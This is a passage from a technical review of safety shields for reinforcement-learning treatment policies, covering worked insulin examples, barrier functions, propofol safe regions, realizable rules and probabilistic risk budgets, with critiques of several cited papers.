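The theorem is that if treatment starts in W and the patient does nothing that the model rules out, the shield always has an action to allow and harm never occurs. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. The patient starts in W. If the patient is in W at step t, the current state is harmless and A(s) contains at least one action, because otherwise step 2 would have marked the state as dangerous. Every response to an allowed action leads to another state in W, so the patient is also in W at step t + 1. The proof does not depend on the policy, so the guarantee holds even if the policy is terrible.

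Alshiekh and colleagues also proved that such a shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, the action carries a risk of harm that no later choice can remove. To allow more actions, a designer has to use a more precise model or accept some risk.

The backward search takes time proportional to the total number of states and transitions in the model. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, current methods can handle billions of states. However, six variables with 100 possible values each already give a trillion states.

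Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Water enters at 1 to 2 litres a second when the valve is open and leaves at up to 1 litre a second. To limit wear, the valve must hold each setting for at least three seconds. Solving the resulting game, which has 602 states, produces a shield that blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because up to 6 litres could flow in before the valve can close again. An insulin injection is a similar commitment, but it lasts for hours.

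### A toy model of insulin

A small model shows how the algorithm works for insulin. Let g be glucose in units of 10 mg/dL, and let b be the further drop in glucose still to come from the previous dose. At each step the policy gives a dose u of 0, 1 or 2, and food raises glucose by m, which is 0 or 1. Then

g′ = g − u − b + m and b′ = u.

Each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 10 mg/dL in the current step and by another 10 in the next. Harm occurs when g is below 7, meaning glucose below 70 mg/dL.

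The algorithm first marks all states with g below 7. It then looks for states in which even a dose of 0 can lead to harm. Without food, a dose of 0 gives g′ = g − b, so the dangerous states are those where g − b is below 7. Three of them look harmless on a glucose meter: g = 7 with b = 1, g = 7 with b = 2, and g = 8 with b = 2. The next pass adds nothing, because after a dose of 0 there is no insulin left to act. The safe region is therefore

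g − b ≥ 7.

After a dose u and no food, g − b falls by 2u. The shield allows the dose if the new value is at least 7, that is, if 2u ≤ g − b − 7.

| g − b | Doses the shield allows |
|---|---|
| 7 or 8 | 0 |
| 9 or 10 | 0 or 1 |
| 11 or more | 0, 1 or 2 |

Suppose g = 10 and b = 1, meaning that glucose is 100 mg/dL and some earlier insulin is still active. A check of only the next step allows a dose of 2, because glucose would fall to 10 − 2 − 1 = 7, which is acceptable. But if the patient doesn't eat, glucose falls to 5, or 50 mg/dL, in the step after that. The shield allows a dose of at most 1, after which glucose falls to 8 and then 7.

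A shield that does not track b must assume the worst case, b = 2. Its condition is 2u ≤ g − 9, so at g = 10 it allows only a dose of 0. This shield needs a third as many states and is just as safe, but it allows less treatment. For a patient with no active insulin, it withholds the first unit until glucose reaches 110 mg/dL, while the full shield allows it at 90.

Dropping b from the model before solving the game would be worse still. The modelled patient could have b = 2 at every step, even if the shield had never given any insulin. Glucose could therefore fall by 20 mg/dL at every step, and the algorithm would mark every state as dangerous. The designer has to solve the game with b included and simplify the result afterwards.

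Food can only raise glucose in this model, so it never makes a low more likely, but exercise can lower glucose. If m could also be −1 at any step, the patient could exercise forever, and there would again be no safe region, because the shield has no action that raises glucose. One remedy is to assume that the patient exercises for at most three more steps. The safe region then becomes g − b − k ≥ 7, where k is the number of those steps still to come. At the start, the shield keeps 30 mg/dL in reserve for exercise that may never happen, and a patient who exercises for a fourth step has no guarantee of safety.

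In the shield construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, behaviour that the model excludes counts as a win for the shield, which may then allow any action. This makes sense in a proof, because nobody can guarantee anything about an environment that breaks the model's assumptions. It's a bad default for a hospital, where an "impossible" glucose reading should trigger an alarm and more caution.

### From exact states to grids

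Glucose and drug concentrations vary continuously, so a computer can't list every possible value. One solution is to divide the range of values into a grid of cells. In *Uppaal Coshy*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that does this automatically. In the underlying method, cell C can lead to cell C′ under action a if at least one point in C can reach a point in C′. The algorithm starts with the cells that contain no harmful point and repeatedly removes any cell from which every action can lead outside the remaining set. Their theorem is that a correct shield for the cells is also correct for the continuous system, provided that each real state has the same allowed actions as its cell.

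A coarse grid makes the shield more cautious than it needs to be. Suppose one cell covers glucose from 70 to 90 mg/dL, the next covers 90 to 110, and glucose can fall by at most 1 mg/dL per step. A patient at 109 would need 40 steps to fall below 70, but only two in the grid model. The upper cell can lead to the lower one because a patient at 90 could fall to 89, and the lower cell can lead to harm because a patient at 70 could fall to 69. Smaller cells reduce this error but increase the size of the model.

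The theorem also requires a complete list of the cells that each cell can reach. For the very general models that *Uppaal Coshy* accepts, no algorithm can always work this out. The tool instead takes a regular set of sample points in each cell, simulates what happens from each, and records where the simulations end. It may miss a rare outcome, so the shield may allow an action that it should block. Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge this and test the finished shield with further simulations, but the theorem does not cover that shield.

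A user can leave variables out of the grid to save computation. The tool then fixes each omitted variable at its initial value, which Brorholt and colleagues warn can make the shield unsafe. In the toy model, if someone omitted b and its initial value was 0, every simulated step would begin with no active insulin, so the model would miss the delayed half of each dose. At g = 9 the shield would allow a dose of 2, which takes g to 7 and then to 5. Assuming the worst value of an omitted variable instead would preserve the guarantee, but the shield would allow less treatment.

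### Barrier functions

A barrier function can describe a safe region without a list of cells. It assigns a number h to each state, which is zero or more inside the region and negative outside it, and the region must contain no harmful states. From every state in the region there must also be an action for which

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) h(present state)

whatever the patient does, where α is a fixed number above 0 and at most 1. If h starts at zero or more, it can never become negative, by the same induction as before. The continuous-time version requires that dh/dt ≥ −αh, where α can be any positive number.

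In the toy model, h = g − b − 7 is a barrier function. Its worst next value is h − 2u, so the condition becomes 2u ≤ αh. With α = 1, this is the rule that the backward search produced. With α = ½, the shield restricts insulin earlier, and at g = 10 and b = 1, where h = 2, it allows none. The more obvious choice, h = g − 7, fails because at g = 7 and b = 2 it equals zero and will become negative at the next step whatever the dose.

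A shield based on a barrier function checks one inequality and, if necessary, replaces the policy's dose with the nearest dose that satisfies it. This takes little computing power even with many variables. Finding the barrier function h is harder, since no method works for every model. Someone must also prove that a suitable action always exists within the limits of the pump, which can add insulin but never remove it.

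### The Glycemic Safety Tube

Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Safety Tube*, developed a method for insulin pumps that resembles a barrier function. They aim to keep glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL for every patient within a stated range, even when nobody tells the pump about meals. They use the Bergman minimal model, which has three equations:

dG/dt = −S_G G − X(G + G_b) + D

dX/dt = −P₂X + P₃I

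dI/dt = −n(I + I_b) + u/V.

G is the difference between glucose and the patient's usual, or basal, level G_b. X is the present effect of insulin on glucose, and I is the difference between insulin in the blood and its basal level I_b. D is the rate at which food raises glucose, u is the pump rate and V is the volume in which insulin spreads. S_G measures how strongly glucose returns to its basal level without extra insulin. P₂, P₃ and n determine how quickly insulin starts and stops working. The proof assumes that S_G, P₂, P₃ and n have known upper and lower bounds and that D never exceeds a known limit D_max.

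The controller works in three stages. It first sets a target for the insulin effect X. This target is zero while glucose is below the middle of the permitted range and rises to a maximum κ₁ at the upper limit. The controller then uses the gap between this target and the estimated X to set a target for insulin in the blood, I. Finally, it uses the gap between that second target and the estimated I to set the pump rate. In the second and third stages, the gap must stay within a band that narrows over time.

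Six feasibility conditions link the controller's settings to the bounds on the patient. Three concern lowering glucose, which requires enough insulin effect to overcome the largest meal, enough insulin in the blood to produce that effect, and enough pump capacity to supply that insulin. The other three concern letting glucose rise. Insulin must leave the blood fast enough, its effect must fade fast enough, and the body must be able to raise glucose at the lower limit despite any remaining insulin effect.

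If all six conditions hold and the patient starts within the required bounds, the theorem guarantees that glucose stays in range and the pump stays within its limits. The proof assumes that glucose or one of the errors reaches its boundary for the first time, then derives a contradiction by showing that the quantity must be moving back inward at that moment.

The Glycemic Safety Tube is a complete controller and cannot be used directly as a shield for a learned policy. It calculates one pump rate, whereas a shield has to determine which of the policy's doses are acceptable. Engineers could use it as a backup that takes over when a learned policy brings the patient too close to a limit. They would then have to prove that the backup always takes over while the patient is still in a state it can handle.

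### Can the conditions hold?

The guarantee is only useful if realistic numbers satisfy the six conditions. The condition at the lower glucose limit is

−S_G G_min > (p_X + Δ_X)(G_min + G_b).

Here p_X is the largest permitted gap between the target for X and the controller's estimate of X, and Δ_X is the largest error in that estimate. The condition can hold only if G_min is a difference from the basal level, because an absolute limit of 70 would make the left side negative and the right side positive. Singh and colleagues simulate a patient with a basal glucose of 80, which makes G_min equal to −10. Their population-average S_G is 0.028 per minute. The left side is then 0.28 and the right side is 70(p_X + Δ_X), so p_X + Δ_X has to be below 0.004 per minute.

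This small number restricts how fast the insulin effect can fade. The fading condition is

P₂(q_X − Δ_X) − P₃(p_I + Δ_I) > (fastest change in the target for X) + (other terms that are never negative).

Here q_X is the final width of the error band for X and is smaller than p_X. The symbols p_I and Δ_I are the corresponding gap and estimation error for insulin in the blood. With P₂ = 0.025, the left side is below 0.025 × 0.004 = 0.0001, so the target for X can't change by more than 0.0001 per minute, each minute.

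But the target has to respond to meals. To overcome the largest meal at the upper limit of 180 mg/dL, κ₁ must be greater than D_max/180. The target rises from zero to κ₁ as glucose goes from 125 to 180, a distance of 55 mg/dL. Somewhere in that range, it must therefore change by at least κ₁/55 for each mg/dL. At any given state, the rates of change of glucose with the largest meal and with no food differ by D_max, so at least one of them is D_max/2 or faster. Combining these gives

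(D_max/180) × (1/55) × (D_max/2) < 0.0001,

so D_max must be below about 1.4 mg/dL per minute.

The meals in the paper's simulation were larger. Glucose peaked at about 167 mg/dL, 87 above the basal level. At the peak it was neither rising nor falling, so food must have been adding glucose at least as fast as the body's regulation was removing it, which was 0.028 × 87 = 2.4 mg/dL per minute. Any extra insulin would make the rate from food higher still. By this arithmetic, the theorem's conditions fail for the simulated patient, whatever settings the controller uses. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the simulation, although Singh and colleagues present the simulation as confirming it.

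A meal limit of 1.4 would make the controller almost unnecessary, because with the pump left at its basal rate, such meals could raise glucose by at most 1.4/0.028 = 50 mg/dL, to 130. The calculation behind this limit also leaves out most of the estimation errors and the variation between patients, both of which make the conditions harder to meet. A higher basal glucose raises the meal limit because it is further from the lower glucose limit. At 110 mg/dL, the same calculation gives about 2.8.

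### Simulation results for the tube

In simulation, the controller still kept glucose between 70 and 180 throughout three days with ten unannounced meals, both for a patient with average parameters and for one three times as sensitive to insulin. It also stayed in range in 300 further runs that varied the patient, the meals or both. However, a linear model-predictive controller, which plans doses with a patient model and has no comparable proof, also kept the first two patients in range 100% of the time. A conventional controller with a barrier-function layer kept them in range 96.9% and 98.5% of the time, respectively, with some readings above 180 after meals.

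Singh and colleagues then tried their controller on a more detailed simulator with 13 state variables. None of the six virtual patients went below 70 mg/dL. With three meals a day, they spent an average of 93.4% of the time in range, but all six went above 180 at some point. This is a good result by clinical standards, but the readings above 180 break the limit the theorem was meant to guarantee. Singh and colleagues say that the guarantee covers only the three-variable model and that extending it is an open problem.

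The three-variable model puts insulin directly into the blood. This simplification is especially important for insulin stacking, because a real pump puts insulin under the skin, and it takes time to reach the blood. The model also omits the delay in the glucose sensor. Singh and colleagues list both delays as future work. Each one lengthens the time between a mistaken dose and the first sign of trouble, so a proof that includes them would probably have to allow less insulin.

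### A safe region for ten patients at once

The same approach applies to anaesthesia. Propofol keeps patients unconscious during surgery but can lower their blood pressure. Yousefi, van Heusden and colleagues (*Reducing Conservatism in Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control of Propofol Anesthesia Using Falsification*, 2018) tried to design a safety system for an automatic propofol pump. They use the viability kernel, which in control theory is the set of states from which at least one permitted infusion schedule keeps the patient within every limit. If the kernel is empty, no permitted schedule can do so from any starting state.

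Nobody knows in advance how a new patient's blood pressure will respond, so the study used ten models fitted to ten at-risk patients and required the system to be safe under all of them. Yousefi and colleagues take the intersection of the ten kernels, which contains the states that can be kept safe under each model separately. In general, this doesn't guarantee safety under all ten at once, because a state might need a high infusion rate under one model and a low rate under another, so that no single rate is safe under both. This problem does not arise for a lower limit on blood pressure alone, because less propofol is then safer under every model.

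The most sensitive of the ten patients determines the dose for everyone, so most patients may get less propofol than they could tolerate. To reduce this caution, the system compares the fall in blood pressure that each model predicts with the measured fall, both expressed as a percentage of the starting value. It discards a model when the two differ by more than 17%, which can enlarge the safe region. In clinical recordings, the first few minutes of data were enough to discard the outlying models.

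The 17% threshold is the largest error between model and measurement among the same ten patients, so the system never discards the right model for any of them. A patient outside this group may not match any of the models. Yousefi and colleagues say their assumption may be unrealistic and call the work a proof of concept.

Too little propofol is also dangerous, because the patient may not be adequately anaesthetised. In an earlier study of 12 patients aged 70 to 85, which Yousefi and colleagues cite, propofol had half of its maximum effect on blood pressure at a concentration of about 2 micrograms per millilitre, but needed more than 7 micrograms per millilitre to have half of its maximum effect on consciousness. A dose large enough for surgery could therefore lower blood pressure a great deal. In practice, anaesthetists add an opioid, which greatly reduces the amount of propofol needed. But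 Yousefi and colleagues say it is unknown whether an automatic system can give every patient enough anaesthesia without causing low blood pressure.

### Rules that leave no permitted action

A set of rules is satisfiable if at least one course of treatment obeys them all. A shield needs the stronger property of realizability, which means that whatever the environment does, some available action obeys the rules. Two sensible rules can each be realizable alone but not together.

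The toy model can show this with an upper limit on glucose. Suppose glucose above 90 mg/dL also counts as harm. At g = 9 and b = 0, the lower limit allows a dose of 0 or 1 unit, but the upper limit requires at least 1 because food could otherwise raise glucose to 100. The shield must give exactly 1 unit, even if the policy proposes none. If the upper limit is 80 mg/dL, the two limits conflict at g = 8 and b = 0, where the upper limit requires at least 1 unit and the lower limit allows none. The backward search then marks every state as dangerous.

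Rules with memory can conflict even without a patient model. Suppose one rule requires a correction dose within two hours whenever glucose goes above 180 mg/dL, and another requires at least three hours between corrections. A patient receives a correction at noon and goes above 180 again at 12:15. The first rule requires another dose by 14:15, while the second forbids one until 15:00. A clinician reviewing the rules one by one could easily miss this conflict, because neither rule looks wrong on its own. Extending the first rule's deadline to three hours would resolve it.

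Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, check before deployment whether a shield's rules can conflict. Their program tries to prove that, for every combination of sensor readings and shield memory, some action satisfies all the rules. If the proof fails, the designer has to change the rules.

The main example is a robot that has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. A second rule stops it from going round in circles by forbidding it to repeat a recent action in the same place. In one version, the robot remembered its last 100 moves and classified its actions into 30 types. The shield always found a permitted action in 500 test runs, but the formal check found that a robot that stayed in one spot could in principle use up all 30 types and have no permitted action left. Other versions failed in as many as 336 of the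 500 runs. Hospital testing could easily miss a conflict like this, especially if it arises only in unusual patients.

This check may run forever without giving an answer when rules combine continuous measurements with unlimited references to the past. Kim and colleagues prove that it always gives an answer if the action and the present state fully determine the next values that the rules use. Dose counters and timers meet this condition because they change in a known way after each dose. The patient's next glucose reading can't be fully determined this way, so rules about glucose need a worst-case model such as the toy model.

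Realizability also doesn't protect against gaps in what the sensors detect. The checked shield removed all collisions for four of the five robot policies that Kim and colleagues tested. The fifth policy, which had no access to the robot's distance sensors, still crashed in about 1% of runs with the full shield. The shield did use those sensors, but some obstacles fell between their beams.

If the rules conflict, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends relaxing the requirements where possible. For treatment, the designer could rank the rules. The algorithm would compute the safe region for the most important rule, such as avoiding severe hypoglycaemia, and then enforce the next rule only through actions that stay inside that region. Before the shield is in use, doctors should decide which rule gives way, because this is a medical decision.

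### Fallback actions and required treatment

When several actions are safe, the shield's choice among them can still affect performance. Kim and colleagues tested a version of their shield that substitutes the safe action closest to the policy's proposal. For the robot policy without distance sensors, this raised the success rate from 47% to 69%, with about the same number of collisions. A shield for insulin could likewise reduce a dose to the largest safe amount instead of cancelling it.

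Some treatments can't wait indefinitely, so the shield may also have to make sure that they happen. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) presents a shield for such open-ended goals. Allowing every action that keeps the goal within reach isn't enough. If the goal is that a patient eventually gets an antibiotic, waiting another hour never makes it impossible, but a policy that waits every hour never achieves it. The shield therefore counts how often the policy has passed up a useful action and makes that action more likely each time. Suppose the policy would choose the antibiotic with a probability of 5%, and the shield adds 10 percentage points for each missed opportunity. After four missed opportunities, the antibiotic has a weight of 45%, which becomes a probability of about 32% when all the weights are rescaled to add up to 100%.

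The proof covers known, finite models. When Anand and colleagues used a crude grid in place of the real dynamics of a simulated moon landing, the shielded craft reached its landing pad in 87% of 200 runs. A steadily rising probability is also a poor way to schedule an urgent drug, because a deadline gives a stronger guarantee.

The method's ability to adjust when an action becomes unavailable is more useful for medicine. In the toy model with only a lower limit, the shield only has to be able to withhold insulin, so a blocked infusion line does not affect the guarantee. With an upper limit as well, the shield sometimes has to give a dose, which a blocked line prevents. Vasopressors present the same problem because the dangerous failure is an unplanned stop. A proof for such drugs has to include the failures that could interrupt them.

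A patient may also already be outside the safe region, because treatment began too late or because the model was wrong. No action is then certain to prevent harm, so the shield needs a separate emergency rule. For low glucose, that rule would be to stop insulin and give sugar.

Including sugar as another action in the game can make the shield allow riskier insulin doses. If sugar raises glucose by 20 mg/dL within one step of the toy model, the three dangerous states with g at 7 or 8 become safe. The shield then allows the dose of 2 at g = 10 and b = 1 that it previously blocked, because sugar can make up for the excess insulin. The patient would depend on getting sugar quickly to correct a low that a smaller dose would have avoided. A more cautious design calculates the safe region without sugar and keeps sugar for emergencies.

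Calling a nurse is another possible fallback. If the nurse takes 30 minutes to arrive, the shield has to call while the patient can still safely wait that long. The model must therefore include the delay, and the guarantee depends on the hospital responding within it.

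## Proofs that the risk of harm stays below a limit

An absolute shield treats unlikely events the same as probable ones, so the mere possibility of exercise left the toy insulin model with an empty safe region. Real treatment has the same problem, because almost every action carries some risk, including doing nothing. An absolute shield would either block everything or allow only the safest action. A probabilistic shield uses the probabilities in the patient model to keep the risk of harm below a chosen limit.

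This research is about MDPs in general. Its main experiments involve delivery drones on a grid, power management and simulated traffic, so applying it to patients is still an extrapolation.

### The risk of harm within h steps

Let Rₕ(s) be the lowest probability of harm within the next h steps that any way of choosing actions can achieve from state s. If s is already harmful, Rₕ(s) = 1. If it isn't, R₀(s) = 0, and for larger h

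Rₕ(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) Rₕ₋₁(s′) and Rₕ(s) = minₐ Rₕ(s, a),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Rₕ(s, a) is the risk of taking action a now and the safest actions afterwards. An algorithm computes these numbers backwards from h = 0, much as in the safety game, but it averages over the patient's responses instead of taking the worst one.

The usual probabilistic shield allows an action if its risk Rₕ(s, a) is at most a threshold θ. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) states the same rule in terms of the probability of staying safe, which is 1 minus the risk. It also adds a fallback for states where every action's risk exceeds θ, in which case the shield allows any action whose risk is within a small margin κ of the lowest.

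Suppose that in the toy model the patient never eats and exercises in 5% of steps, which lowers glucose by an extra 10 mg/dL. At g = 7 with no active insulin, a single bout of exercise causes harm. The recursion gives R₁ = 0.05, R₂ = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975 and R₃ = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0975 = 0.143. At g = 10 and b = 1, the three doses have these risks:

| Dose | Risk of harm within 3 steps | Risk of harm within 12 steps |
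|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 2% |
| 1 | 14% | 46% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |

With a threshold of 1% and a horizon of three steps, the shield allows only a dose of 0. Raising the threshold to 15% also allows a dose of 1. With a threshold of 1% and a horizon of 12 steps, even a dose of 0 fails, so the shield has to use its fallback.

The horizon therefore matters as much as the threshold. With a one-step horizon, the shield would calculate a 5% risk for a dose of 2, although that dose is certain to cause harm by the second step. Nothing in this model raises glucose, so every action eventually leads to harm, and a shield with an unlimited horizon couldn't distinguish good doses from bad ones.

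*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that computes the risk of every combination of state and action in advance, then works as a pre-shield. In one test environment, which has slippery ground beside lava, the risk threshold of either 1% or 0.1% determines how far from the lava the policy has to stay.

### How small risks add up

A local threshold limits the risk of each decision separately. The shield does not account for the risks a policy has already taken, which Brorholt and colleagues accept to keep the computation manageable. Suppose the threshold is 1% and an insulin policy takes a 1% risk at each of the 288 five-minute decisions in a day. If the failures are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁸⁸, or about 94%. In the sepsis problem, which has 18 decisions, the probability is about 17%.

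The simplest remedy is to divide the total allowed risk equally among the decisions. By the union bound, the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities, even if the events are not independent. Limiting the risk of each of a day's 288 decisions to 0.05/288, which is about 0.00017 or one in 5,760, therefore keeps the daily total at or below 5%. Keeping the total at 5% for a whole year would require a limit of about one in 2.1 million per decision.

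Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, build a shield on this idea. They set a risk limit εₜ for each step t so that the limits add up to at most the total ε. For a course of T steps, each limit can be ε/T. The shield carries out the policy's action only if the risk would stay below εₜ with a separately trained backup policy taking over afterwards. Otherwise, the backup policy acts immediately. The method works on the product model, so it also covers rules that depend on history.

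For treatment with no fixed end, the limits have to shrink so that their sum stays finite. If each limit is half the previous one, starting from 2.5%, the twentieth is below one in ten million. A policy that doses insulin every five minutes would reach the twentieth limit in under two hours.

The backup policy's risk also counts toward the total. If even the safest treatment carries a 2% risk from the start, a 5% limit on total risk leaves only 3 percentage points for the learned policy. The guarantee holds from the first step only if the transition probabilities are known exactly. When the program has to estimate them, Goodall and Belardinelli offer statistical guarantees, and a version without a model becomes reliable only as learning converges.

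### Spending a budget over time

An even split wastes much of the allowance, because a policy can't transfer the unused share of a quiet night to a difficult meal. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, uses a running budget instead. Each action has a cost, and the shield compares it with a threshold

τₜ = (B − Cₜ) / (T − t),

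where B is the whole budget, Cₜ the cost so far and T − t the number of steps left. If the proposed action costs more than τₜ, the shield substitutes a cheaper one. No step can take more than an equal share of what remains, so the total never exceeds B. The proof assumes that a cheap enough substitute always exists.

Tomashevskiy describes the threshold as tightening once cost has accumulated, but the formula can't do this while the assumption holds, because a step that takes at most an equal share of the remaining allowance leaves at least as large a share for each later step. The policy can therefore save some of its allowance for later, but it can't use more than an equal share early. A separate factor does lower the threshold in dense or changing traffic. Under the hypothetical limit of 5 litres of fluid in six four-hour steps, the first threshold is 0.83 litres, so the shield would block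 a litre at the start, when doctors often want to give fluid quickly. A plain counter of the total given would allow the litre and still enforce the limit.

The tests used four simulated driving tasks in which traffic changed to varying degrees. On average, the shield reduced the collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%, but in the version of the merging task where traffic changed most, the rate fell only from 2.5% to 2.0%. The limit in these tests applied to total closeness to other vehicles or the edge of the road, not to the probability of a crash, and some crashes still happened.

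The same accounting can limit the probability of harm if it counts the risk that each action adds, Rₕ(s, a) − Rₕ(s), where h is the number of steps left. Over a fixed number of steps, the total probability of harm equals the lowest possible risk at the start plus the average total risk that the policy adds. If no course of treatment may add more than B, the total is therefore at most R(s₀) + B, where s₀ is the starting state. For example, if the lowest possible risk is 2% and the limit is 5%, the policy may add three percentage points. It could make three decisions that add one point each, at any time of day, whereas an even split of the three points would allow about 0.01 points per decision. The monitor needs just one more counter, but the calculation requires a correct patient model.

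*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the model with a learned estimate of future cost. Its shield compares this estimate with the remaining budget and lowers the probability of actions that are likely to exceed it, without forbidding them. The paper calls the result a soft risk signal and does not claim a hard certificate.

### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

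An absolute shield can prevent all harm without blocking any policy that was already safe. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can keep the risk of harm within a limit strictly between 0 and 100% without blocking some policies that already met that limit. The proof covers shields that use the whole history, including the probabilities with which the policy chose its earlier actions, so more memory would not help.

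The proof needs only two branches. Suppose an operation leads to complication A in half of patients and complication B in the other half. Each complication has one harmless treatment and one that always causes harm, and the overall limit on harm is 50%. A policy that chooses the harmful treatment only for A, or only for B, harms 50% of patients and so meets the limit. A policy that chooses it for both complications harms every patient and exceeds the limit.

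When a patient develops complication A and the policy proposes the harmful treatment, the shield cannot determine what the policy would have done for B. If it blocks the treatment, it interferes with the first policy, which was within the limit. If it allows the treatment, then to keep the overall risk within the limit it must block the harmful treatment for B, which interferes with the second policy.

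The numbers are extreme only for simplicity. The same argument applies to a limit of 5% if 10% of patients develop one of the two complications and the rest recover without harm, because harming half of that 10% reaches the limit. The argument fails when the limit is zero, because choosing the harmful treatment in either branch then violates the limit regardless of the treatment chosen in the other.

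The theorem covers shields that must work with any policy and observe only the course of treatment that actually happens. Engineers who have a frozen policy and a trusted patient model can avoid the dilemma by calculating the policy's total risk before deploying it, but they have to repeat the calculation whenever the policy changes.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Since a shield observes only one branch, it has to make some assumption about the others. The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues assumes the safest possible choices there. It keeps a running total called the incurred risk,

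Σₖ Pr(hₖ) × (risk after the policy's choice at step k − lowest possible risk at step k),

where Pr(hₖ) is the probability of reaching that point in the course. Once a choice would push this total above the limit minus R(s₀), the shield permits only the safest actions. It never interferes with a policy that is within the limit, but it doesn't guarantee the limit. In the two-branch example, the harmful treatment for A has an incurred risk of 0.5 × 1 = 50%, so the shield allows it. It allows the one for B for the same reason, and every patient comes to harm.

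The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous choices in the other branches and blocks risky actions until the policy has been cautious enough to make up for them. It guarantees the limit but blocks many harmless policies. In one of the paper's examples, the last of three steps always carries a 10% risk, and each of the first two offers a choice between no risk and another 10%. The total risk is then between 10% and 27.1%. Suppose the limit is 20% and the policy chooses by coin toss at the first step. The optimistic shield allows this because it raises the minimum risk by 4.5 percentage points, and the limit leaves room for 10. The pessimistic shield blocks it because the maximum risk must fall by 7.1 points to meet the limit, and the coin toss lowers it by only about 4.

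A saturated shield lies between these two. It guarantees the limit, but allowing any other policy would break that guarantee. Heck and colleagues prove that such a shield always exists, and usually there are many. In the two-branch example, each number p between 0 and 1 gives a shield that allows the harmful treatment with probability up to p for complication A and up to 1 − p for complication B. With p = 1, all the permitted harm falls on patients with complication A. There is no mathematical reason to prefer one value of p, so in medicine the choice would be an ethical decision about which patients bear the risk.

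Suppose the limit on the risk of harm is 5% and a rare complication affects 4% of patients. A policy that harms all of these patients stays within the limit, so the optimistic shield and some saturated shields allow it, because they limit only the average risk. A local threshold in each state, or a budget of added risk for each course of treatment, would block such a policy but would also allow less elsewhere.

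### Building a shield from recorded choices

Heck and colleagues approach a saturated shield step by step, using a log of what a policy has done. They give no general method for computing one directly. The first version of the shield allows only the safest actions. For each recorded history, the program then calculates the highest risk that any policy could reach if the shield also allowed the logged choice. It adds the choice to the shield only if this risk is within the limit.

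Every version of the shield is safe, and the versions approach a saturated shield as the log grows. But the order of the log matters, because an unimportant choice added early can use up allowed risk, leaving too little for a useful one later. With hospital data, which patients happened to come first could determine which treatments the shield allows.

The program can also start without a log and update the shield after each completed course. It must not update the shield during a course. If it did so in the two-branch example, it would add the harmful treatment for whichever complication the patient turned out to have, and every patient could then receive that treatment.

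The experiments used four models: a corridor with a pit, a power-management problem, and two delivery drones on grids of different sizes. Heck and colleagues tested policies that ignored safety, cautious policies and random ones, each with three limits. With a limit of 20%, the policies that ignored safety gave these results over courses of 50 steps:

| Model (number of states) | Harm without a shield | Choices allowed by a shield that permits only the safest actions | Local shield: harm / choices allowed | Shield built from a log: harm / choices allowed |
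|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor (15) | 12.5% | 2% | 12.5% / 74% | 12.5% / 97% |
| Power management (797) | 47.9% | 77% | 47.9% / 100% | 9.7% / 91% |
| Small drone grid (1,859) | 24.0% | 21% | 24.0% / 100% | 20.0% / 66% |
| Large drone grid (about 87,000) | 91.2% | 16% | 13.9% / 92% | 20.0% / 74% |

The local shield allows actions that are somewhat riskier than the safest one. It exceeded the limit twice because it blocked nothing, but on the large drone grid it stayed within the limit and was more permissive than the shield built from a log. Another local shield, which compares risks by their ratio, allowed no risky action in any model because each model had a policy with zero risk, and any multiple of zero is zero.

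Medical limits would usually be tighter than 20%, and the gains were small at a limit of 1%, which leaves hardly any room for risky actions even with a better proof. In power management, the shield built from a log allowed 79% of choices, while the shield that permits only the safest actions allowed 77%. The figures were 22% and 21% on the small drone grid, and both shields allowed 16% on the large one.

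The new shields would be fast enough for insulin or sepsis treatment. The slowest handled about 700 decisions a second, and none needed more than 500 megabytes of extra memory. In most cases, 40,000 recorded steps brought the shield close to its final permissiveness.

Matching histories would be much harder in medicine. The shield allows a risky choice only after a history that it has stored, and histories recur often in a 15-state corridor but not among patients. With 25 dose combinations, there are 390,625 possible dose sequences in the first four sepsis decisions, before counting any differences between the patients. That is about 20 times the number of patients in the MIMIC-III sepsis data. Clinicians use some sequences far more often than others, but many new patients would still have a history that the shield has not stored.

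A version that ignores history avoids this problem but usually allows fewer choices. On the small drone grid with the 20% limit, it allowed 24% of choices, compared with 66% for the version with memory. In power management it allowed 92%, slightly more than the version with memory. Heck and colleagues also propose a compromise that remembers only the last few steps.

### When the probabilities are estimates

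All of these calculations assume that the transition probabilities are correct. If an action has caused no harm in 100 recorded uses, the obvious estimate of its risk is zero, but a true risk of 3% would produce the same record about one time in 20. A shield that relies on single estimates can therefore allow dangerous actions. Robust shields give each probability a range and assume the worst values within it.

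Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compute such a shield from a fixed dataset. They assume that the designer can say which states are unsafe and which next states are possible after each action, leaving only the probabilities to estimate. Around each estimate they place a margin

η = √( ln(2/δ_T) / 2N ),

where N is the number of times the action appears in the data for that state. To find δ_T, they divide the accepted chance of error for the whole model by the number of transitions. By the union bound, all the ranges are then correct at once with the desired confidence. The shield allows an action if its worst-case probability of reaching a target state without passing through an unsafe one is high enough. This is a local threshold, so risks can still add up over a course.

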